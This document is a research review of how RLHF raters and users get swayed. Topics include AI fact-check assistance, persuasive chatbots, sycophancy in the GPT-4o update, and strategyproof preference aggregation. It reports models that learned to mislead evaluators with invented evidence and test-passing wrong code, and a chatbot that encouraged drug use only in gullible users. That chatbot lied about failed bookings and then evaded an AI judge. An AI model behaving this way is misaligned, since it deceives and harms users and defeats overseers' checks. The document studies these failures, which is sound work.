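*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-check help raters and which mislead them. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. On 1,918 sentences with carefully checked answers, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and an unassisted rater 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters 71.3%.

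The researchers focused on these harder sentences because a sensible system would let the AI handle the rest. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work, with about 72 people per group. Accuracy clearly improved only when raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or conclusion. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters.

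When the AI's hidden conclusion was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the quotations and 64.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The baseline figures are slightly inconsistent. Given how often the AI was right, 71.3% and 61.5% imply an overall baseline of about 67%, so the overall gain may have been larger than four points.

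Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and conclusion did better still when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, which cancelled most of the benefit. Showing raters two AI fact-checks with opposite conclusions neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored both.

The best system sent the harder sentences to raters who saw the quotations, and took their majority vote. It was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But when Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's full reasoning, conclusion and confidence now made raters less accurate overall, so an assistant that helps new raters can harm experienced ones.

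### Repeating the AI's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for the same pattern in a wider range of tasks, from detecting lies by AI models to judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or worked through a series of smaller questions from Gemini, many with answers already filled in. The table compares the accuracy of groups of three raters who decided by vote.

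| Assistance | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Claude Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed little because a large loss and a large gain nearly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet by itself got 34.7% of the questions wrong. On those questions, raters with its help were 16.1 points less accurate, which lowered their overall accuracy by 5.6 points. Gains on the other questions raised it by 4.8 points, leaving a net fall of 0.8. A developer who looked only at the total would miss that raters had become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

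The effects also depended on the task. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. The three possible answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that require a web search. The assistant had no search tool for these questions, so one with search might have lowered accuracy less.

Shi and colleagues also describe a case in which a chatbot assumed a user was male when answering a question about eating disorders, then said it had no information about the user's gender. Three unassisted raters correctly called this deceptive. The AI assistant's main suggestion was that the chatbot had been truthful, and two of the three assisted raters agreed. In another case, an AI trading agent admitted in a report that it had considered an insider tip. Three unassisted raters correctly judged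 that the report was not deceptive. All three assisted raters said it was, though with less confidence.

Different raters worked with and without help, so the researchers did not observe anyone changing a verdict in these cases. They also picked cases with large effects and could not confirm that raters had been assigned to the conditions at random. Some of the differences may therefore come from the raters rather than the assistance. The pattern is still consistent with Jain and colleagues' experiments, in which each group of raters saw a different form of help and those who saw the AI's conclusions tended to copy its errors.

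### AI advice on moral questions

AI advice also changes people's moral judgments, where researchers can't count errors as easily as they can in fact-checking. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) recounts a 2023 study in which Krügel and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Most people agreed with the sacrifice when ChatGPT recommended it, but only a minority did when it advised against it.

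*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) also found that an AI model that explained its answers swayed people's judgments of moral dilemmas about as much as a human majority did. The study adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. Its 165 participants judged the dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms.

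In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI-written argument against it. The study had no comparison group that read arguments by people, so it doesn't show that AI arguments are more persuasive than human ones. Some of the reversals might have happened without the argument. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale within a week, though participants were given no argument.

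*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) included a better control. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four others with a chatbot given no such instruction. Judgments moved only after conversations with the first chatbot, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the shifts were larger, at 1.0 to 2.1. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and didn't realise that one was meant to persuade them.

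The sample is small, but the result makes it harder to identify firmly held verdicts by repeating questions, because a rater whose judgment had shifted in this way might give the same new verdict every time. The chatbot could also make people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. Its success in changing their judgments is therefore not evidence that the new ones were better, although some of its arguments may have been good.

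### Does distress change what raters reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's emotional state could influence her verdicts without anyone trying to persuade her. They suggest that people under sustained strain, such as from reading about abuse and self-harm all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

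Their calculation shows how a small effect could matter. Suppose distress affects a fifth of verdicts, and in those cases makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's share of all verdicts rises by $0.2 \times 0.15$, or 3 percentage points. If the pair would otherwise have split evenly, the comforting answer gains a reward advantage of about 0.12. Ideal training then multiplies the policy's odds of giving that answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight that keeps the policy close to its starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds more than triple.

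These inputs are illustrations, because nobody has measured them. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain changed the verdicts of preference raters. They predict that raters will increasingly favour comforting answers as exposure to distressing material grows, and that the resulting models will be unusually comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral ones. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the first prediction. Outsiders can test models' answers, but a model may be comforting for many other reasons, including its developer's intentions.

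### When does an influence supply a reason?

The size of a change in a rater's verdict doesn't show whether the influence that caused it was legitimate. An influence *informs* a rater if it gives her a true consideration that bears on which answer is better, in a form she can check or has good grounds to trust. It *manipulates* her if it changes her verdict without doing this, whether or not anyone intends it to.

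Suppose a rater in the headache case missed the line about the fall and chose the kinder answer, B. An assistant points out the line and quotes medical guidance that recommends seeing a doctor after a head injury, and she switches to A. The assistant has informed her, because she can name what changed her mind and would reconsider if the quotation turned out to be invented.

If the assistant shows only its conclusion, "A is better", the rater may still have a reason to switch, but that reason is only as good as the assistant's record on similar cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, an individual rater who always deferred to the AI would have become more accurate across all sentences but less accurate on the harder ones. A rater can't easily tell whether a case is one of the harder ones, particularly if the assistant sounds equally sure either way.

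Now suppose the assistant confidently and falsely states that medical guidance advises rest at home after such a fall, and a rater who had chosen A switches to B. To her, this looks the same as the correct fact-check, and she may have reasoned carefully from what she read. But the false claim gives her only an apparent reason to switch, so her new verdict shouldn't be used to correct a reward model. This is true whether somebody designed the assistant to deceive her or it made a mistake. Anyone who later finds the error has a good reason to reopen her verdict, and she would probably agree.

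A reworded question is different because it may contain no claim that could be true or false. A rater might pick A when asked "Which answer is better?" and B when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" She may understand both questions the same way and be reacting to the phrasing, in which case the wording has manipulated her. Or she may take "better" to mean medically sound and "prefer" to mean pleasant to read, in which case she has answered two different questions and both verdicts can stand. Asking her what she took each question to mean could help, although the stockings experiment suggests that people often can't say what influenced them.

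Some questions also give the rater information, such as "Did either answer take the fall into account?", which directs her to a fact she would consider important. But whoever writes the questions chooses which facts to point out, and could steer her without saying anything false by asking only about one answer's faults. An assistant that shows quotations without a conclusion could do the same by leaving out those that support the other side. To find out whether true evidence has misled a rater, developers would therefore also need to check what she did not see.

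## Does training on human approval teach a model to influence the people who judge it?

A policy can learn to sway the people who judge it even if nobody designed it to. Suppose raters in the headache case give higher approval to answers that are medically sound, and also to answers that sound confident. Training reinforces an answer equally whether it gains a point by asking about the fall or by sounding surer. If a confident tone is easier to produce than sound medical advice, training will mostly make the policy's answers sound more confident.

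During ordinary RLHF training, the policy interacts only with the reward model, so it can learn about the raters only through the ratings they gave. If flattery swayed the raters, the reward model scores flattery highly and the policy learns to flatter. Some developers also train on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which ties the policy's training more directly to the people who judge it.

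A policy can win undeserved approval by hiding a flaw from the person judging it, or by changing what that person wants. Experiments have mostly tested for hidden flaws. Changes in what people want are harder to analyse, because they leave it unclear whose judgment the policy should satisfy.

### When the judge changes along with the answer

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning to cover people who change. In the standard model, an AI system's actions move the world from one state to another, and one fixed reward function scores every step. The extended model adds a person's *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which includes any beliefs, moods or values that affect how she evaluates the system. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and an action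 can change both the world $s$ and the person:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Somebody must now decide which $\theta$ should evaluate each step before the total reward can be computed. The decision doesn't matter if one policy is best according to every $\theta$ the person could reach. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

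In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original view.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them. Over $H$ steps, the total is $10H$ if it leaves him alone and $-100 + 100(H-1)$ if it shows him conspiracy theories every time. Influencing him gives the higher total when there are three or more steps. With three, the total is 100 instead of 30. Recommender systems that maximise clicks work roughly like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

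Learning Bob's preferences once and freezing them works well if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a believer when the developers collect his verdicts, the frozen reward model favours keeping him a believer. If he later loses interest, the system would get more reward by drawing him back in.

A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the difference between three standards that are easy to confuse. Derek wants to be a poet but dislikes the life once he has it. His AI assistant can encourage him or do nothing. This version lasts three months and uses invented scores. With encouragement, Derek spends the month writing and soon hates it. Without encouragement, he does something else and his ambition returns. He values each month of poetry at 10 while ambitious and at −10 while writing. He values other months at 0.

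| What the assistant does | Judged by his initial preferences | Judged by his preferences at the time | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages him for three months | **30** | −30 | −30 |
| Never encourages him | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Encourages him for two months, then stops | 20 | −20 | **20** |

Each standard favours a different policy. The last standard favours the strangest one, in which the assistant keeps Derek at his desk for two miserable months and then lets him quit, so that he recovers his ambition and looks back on the poetry with admiration.

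### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Turns Bob into a believer |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that lasts until then |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in her views, and keeps Derek writing |
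| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve, and still keeps Derek writing |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, provided that her views develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers at each step, ignoring the future | Shows clickbait that she later resents |
| Privileged | That of one cognitive state, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose the state, and the system may still push her away from it |
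| Unambiguous improvement | Every state she could reach must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Permits only inaction with Bob |

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. Some of the failures are also open to dispute. A defender of the real-time objective could argue that Bob is better off as a believer, since he gets more of what he wants. Carroll and colleagues reply that this treats 100 points from the believer as equal to 100 points from the sceptic, although nobody has a reliable way to compare them. A person could also exaggerate her present preferences to outweigh those she expects to have later.

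Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may already have persuaded them. The comparison is loose, since reading one answer rarely changes what a person values, though it can easily change what they believe about the answer.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew the right answers and had thorough tests for the programs, so they could compare approval with correctness.

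The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. For each task, they judged outputs that the model produced for 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
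|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. If it had not changed in programming, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to wrong programs, because errors rose as much as approvals did. In the first row, errors rose much more than approvals, so the evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

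The outputs had changed, but the evaluators were not putting in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Earlier arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while later ones were consistent and cited plausible but invented evidence. The later programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program it replaced.

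Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because no reward model learned from people's verdicts. Instead, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote about that many simple tests themselves. This reward was a reasonable substitute, since it correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. The evaluators wanted correct answers throughout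 both tasks, and the models didn't need to change that because they could exploit what the evaluators didn't have time to check.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

Users differ in how easily an AI system can win their approval, and a chatbot may learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. They trained the chatbot on the clicks after each round of conversations and used the updated version in the next round.

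They built four settings in which harmful behaviour would earn approval. Some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and others wanted agreement with their political views. A third group asked whether to try something risky and tended to be pleased if they tried it. The last group wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use, endorsed extreme political opinions, left out the risks of dangerous activities, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

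The researchers then made only some users in the drug-use setting susceptible, by giving them profiles that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other profiles described independent people who would punish harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice, which would earn more approval than any other combination. This behaviour is also hard to detect, because a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

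Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to detect.

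No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues concede that their setting with risky activities is unrealistic. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

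### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's replies validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

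The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on approval too. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and released it because of the users' response. Testing whether people like a model can't show whether they like it for bad reasons. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

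This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the clicks.

### Do people reward flattery?

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that people approve of sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some talked to a model that tended to affirm what the user had done, and the rest to one that did not. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale.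 They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Even so, they rated the quality of its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a second experiment, 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts. The effects on their judgments were larger, and they also preferred the affirming answers.

In the hypothetical conflicts, an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence in being right was probably a mistake. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. But an affirming model's support is weak evidence of which ones were, because it affirms people whether or not they are right.

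Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. Using only these posts exaggerates the problem, since a model could only err by being too lenient. However, the models also endorsed people's actions more often than human advisers did on a broader set of questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-4o episode shows how quickly an update can change a model's behaviour, so the figures don't show how the newest models compare.

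Everyday use provides similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

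The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, also examined a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the riskier answer. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models or the people giving feedback had changed. They note that high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to somebody else, which isn't always harmful.

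### Can developers remove the incentive?

One proposal is to stop the system from planning far ahead. With only two steps, the system gets no reward for influencing Bob and 20 for leaving him alone, so a short horizon protects him. It also prevents the system from learning forms of influence that take many steps. But a system with a short horizon ignores harms that appear later. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks before it erodes users' trust, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harmful behaviour emerged even in conversations of only one or two exchanges.

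OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, by contrast, should discourage flattery that users tire of, but it could reward influence that makes users easier to satisfy.

Developers could instead penalise or forbid influence. The penalty in ordinary RLHF, with weight $\beta$, doesn't limit changes in people's views, only how far the policy's answers move from the starting model's. Forbidding influence requires estimating how a person would have changed without the system, which is hard to define for a recommender because it has to show people something. A strict ban would also stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job.

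Asking people to judge later, once they have seen the consequences, catches some mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given at the time of drafting would not have reflected that regret. But a later judgment helps only if the influence has worn off or the person has learned something new. If Bob still holds his new belief, he will approve of whatever persuaded him. Waiting two weeks would also not have exposed the persuasive chatbot's lasting influence on moral judgments.

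### When a change of mind is an improvement

All of these remedies face the objection that people often want an AI system to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges, so she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

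These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike. A rule that stops the recommender from converting Bob to conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise. Some people will accept that result, since nudging a tired person against her wishes is paternalistic. Anyone who wants to allow the nudge but forbid the conversion needs information that the scores don't contain.

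The most useful information to add is how the preference changed. Bob's new preference rests on false claims, and he would probably lose it if he learned this. Diana's rests on how she feels after exercise, so correcting her beliefs would not remove it. The distinction between informing and manipulating a rater is similar, but it doesn't fully cover Diana's case, because the trainer changes her mood without giving her a reason.

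Diana's earlier wishes could help settle her case. If she had asked the trainer on a good day to ignore her complaints on a bad one, nudging her would carry out her own plan. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can evaluate changes in their own preferences, which would let the model represent such a request. But earlier wishes can't always settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget the rule. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have reasonably decided that the rule was too strict.

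Sharma and colleagues use authenticity as their standard, counting a value judgment as distorted if it departs from the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. This standard fits someone whom a chatbot has talked into a view she would normally reject. It is harder to apply when the principles themselves change, as they might when a good argument persuades someone to abandon a belief she has held for years. Her thumbs-up would look the same as one from someone who merely enjoyed being flattered. To tell them apart, a developer would need a record of what each person read before clicking and would have to check whether it was true.

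## Can raters steer the model by misreporting what they prefer?

Raters can also influence the model deliberately, by reporting preferences they don't have. Suppose three raters each say how cautious a medical assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 4, 5 and 6. If the developers train the assistant to match the average, its caution will be 5. The third rater can get the 6 she wants by reporting 9, because the average of 4, 5 and 9 is 6.

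She can't do this if the developers use the median, the middle of the three reports. Any report from her above 5 leaves the median at 5, and any report below 5 lowers it. The first rater, who wants a lower value, can only leave the median at 5 or raise it, and the second already has what she wants. A rule is *strategyproof* if, as here, nobody can ever do better by misreporting.

Under averaging, false reports do harm even when they cancel out. If the first rater responds by reporting 0 and the third raises hers to 10, the average is 5 again, and neither can move it further in her direction. The assistant is as cautious as it would have been with honest raters, but a reward model trained to predict individual raters would learn two false preferences. Asking the question again wouldn't expose the false reports, because a rater who lies can give the same answer every time.

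### What one rater can gain

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem in RLHF. Their model has $k$ raters, and each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ might measure how complete and how warm an answer is, and $\theta_i$ contains the weights that rater $i$ gives them. Each rater compares pairs of answers, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and chooses as someone with those weights would. She wants the final policy to score well by her true weights.

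Let $J_i(D_i, D_{-i})$ be the reward she can expect, by her true weights, from the policy that results when she submits data $D_i$ and the other raters submit $D_{-i}$. A training method is strategyproof if

$$J_i(D_i^{\text{true}}, D_{-i}) \ge J_i(D_i^{\text{false}}, D_{-i})$$

for every rater, every false set of weights and anything the other raters submit.

Raters can steer existing methods by misreporting what they prefer. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, the method picks the answer with the highest total reward for two raters. The first cares only about, say, completeness, and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on completeness and 0 on warmth. If the first rater falsely reports that she dislikes warmth as much as she likes completeness, the method picks B, her preferred answer, instead of A.

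| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for the first rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True reward for the second rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| First rater's reward according to her false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The lie gains her 0.25 and costs the second rater 0.50.

The loss can be far larger. Suppose ten raters each get a reward of 1 from A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. If everyone reports honestly, the method picks A. But suppose B also uses British spelling, which no rater cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about spelling, and gives it more weight than the other ten together give to what they like about A, the method picks B and the total reward falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove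 that one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

Developers could stop that lie by scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size. But the lie in the table would still work, because B would then score 0.53 and A would score 0.50.

### Why a strategyproof method must sometimes do badly

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on voting rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the same voter's favourite.

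Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theorem to RLHF by turning rankings into rewards. Each rater values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and all others at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would have to pick a winner from these preferences, so it would also be a strategyproof voting rule. It must therefore either always follow the same rater's preferences or be able to produce at most two of the possible answers.

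If a strategyproof method obeys one of ten raters, it picks her favourite answer even when the other nine rank it last and rank her second choice first. The total reward can then be about 1, when her second choice would have given almost 10. In general, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. If the best average reward is 1, the shortfall in that case is at least $(k-1)/k$, or 0.9 with ten raters. A method limited to two answers can do even worse, because all the raters may prefer a third.

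Choosing at random doesn't remove the limit. Gibbard later proved that if raters can never gain by misreporting, a random rule must be a lottery between dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed options. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth almost 1, and value everything else at about 0. The shared second choice is a compromise worth almost 10 in total, but a randomly chosen dictator would pick her own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total. The two-option rules might include the compromise, but if there are many possible compromises, at least one will almost never win.

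These worst cases require sharp conflict between raters. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested a strategyproof method, equivalent to letting a random person decide each case, on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. They prove that the method's worst-case loss has no limit, but in all four datasets it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. On kidneys and food, people disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which way to decide.

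Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a separate vote on each case is strategyproof. Each case in their model offers only two answers, so voting for the one you like less can only make it more likely to win. A chatbot writing freely can give far more than two answers, so the problem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified applies again.

In the same two-answer model, ordinary RLHF on pooled labels becomes strategyproof if the cases in training match those in use and raters never waver, but real raters do. If one of ten raters would naturally pick A 60% of the time, she can raise A's share of the labels by 4 percentage points by always picking it. By Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, she is misreporting because she answers like someone with a stronger preference, though she might reasonably think she is just being decisive.

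### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that carries the median over to RLHF:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from her own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that fit her data reasonably well.
3. For every combination of weights within those ranges, take the median weight on each feature across the raters.
4. Score each policy by whichever of these medians is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

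The last step makes the method pessimistic, since it guards against errors in the estimates. Those errors can also shift the median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The number $\kappa_i$ is smaller when a rater's comparisons cover more of the policies that training could produce. She can't change it by misreporting, because it depends on the answers she sees, not the ones she picks. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit on what she can gain by misreporting.

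If the comparisons cover the best policy well, the method's shortfall from that policy is at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding raters ($k$) shrinks the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, developers would need four times as many comparisons from each rater ($n$), or eight times as many in total.

The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that developers can set each feature independently. For example, they can make an answer as complete as they like, however warm it is. The attainable combinations of features then fill a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. The best policy maximises each feature whose median weight is positive and minimises each one whose median weight is negative. Each rater in effect votes yes or no on every feature, and she can't gain by voting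 against her own view.

Real features often conflict, as completeness and warmth do in the choice between A and B. Suppose three raters weight completeness and warmth at (1, 0.4), (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). The median weights are 0.2 for completeness and 0.4 for warmth, so A wins by 0.30 to 0.15. The first rater slightly prefers B, which scores 0.75 under her own weights, compared with 0.70 for A. If she falsely reports a warmth weight of 0, the median for warmth falls to 0 and B wins by 0.15 to 0.10.

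Another drawback of the median is that it ignores how strongly raters feel. Suppose developers can set three features anywhere from −1 to 1. Each feature has a weight of 5 for a different third of the raters and −1 for everyone else. All three median weights are −1, so the policy sets every feature to −1 and each rater gets −5 + 1 + 1 = −3. Setting every feature to 1 would give each rater 3.

This example also undermines the claim that the method approaches the best policy as raters and comparisons increase. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically. Here the average is 1, but the median stays at −1 however many raters join.

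### Making honesty pay

Another approach is to charge people for the effect of their reports on others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals, that share the cost of training one model. They prove that without payments a group can usually gain by exaggerating, for example by understating how much it values its least favourite answer.

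They then adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme from auction theory, in which each participant pays for the loss that her report causes everyone else. In the two-rater example, the first rater pays nothing for an honest report, because the second would have chosen A anyway. The false report gains her 0.25, but she must pay 0.50 for the second rater's loss, so she does better by telling the truth. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) designs charges for raters who divide 100% between several answers according to how much they like each one.

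These schemes suit customers who share a bill better than they suit employees. A company would have to dock raters' pay for having influence, and a rich group could afford more influence than a poor one that cared just as much.

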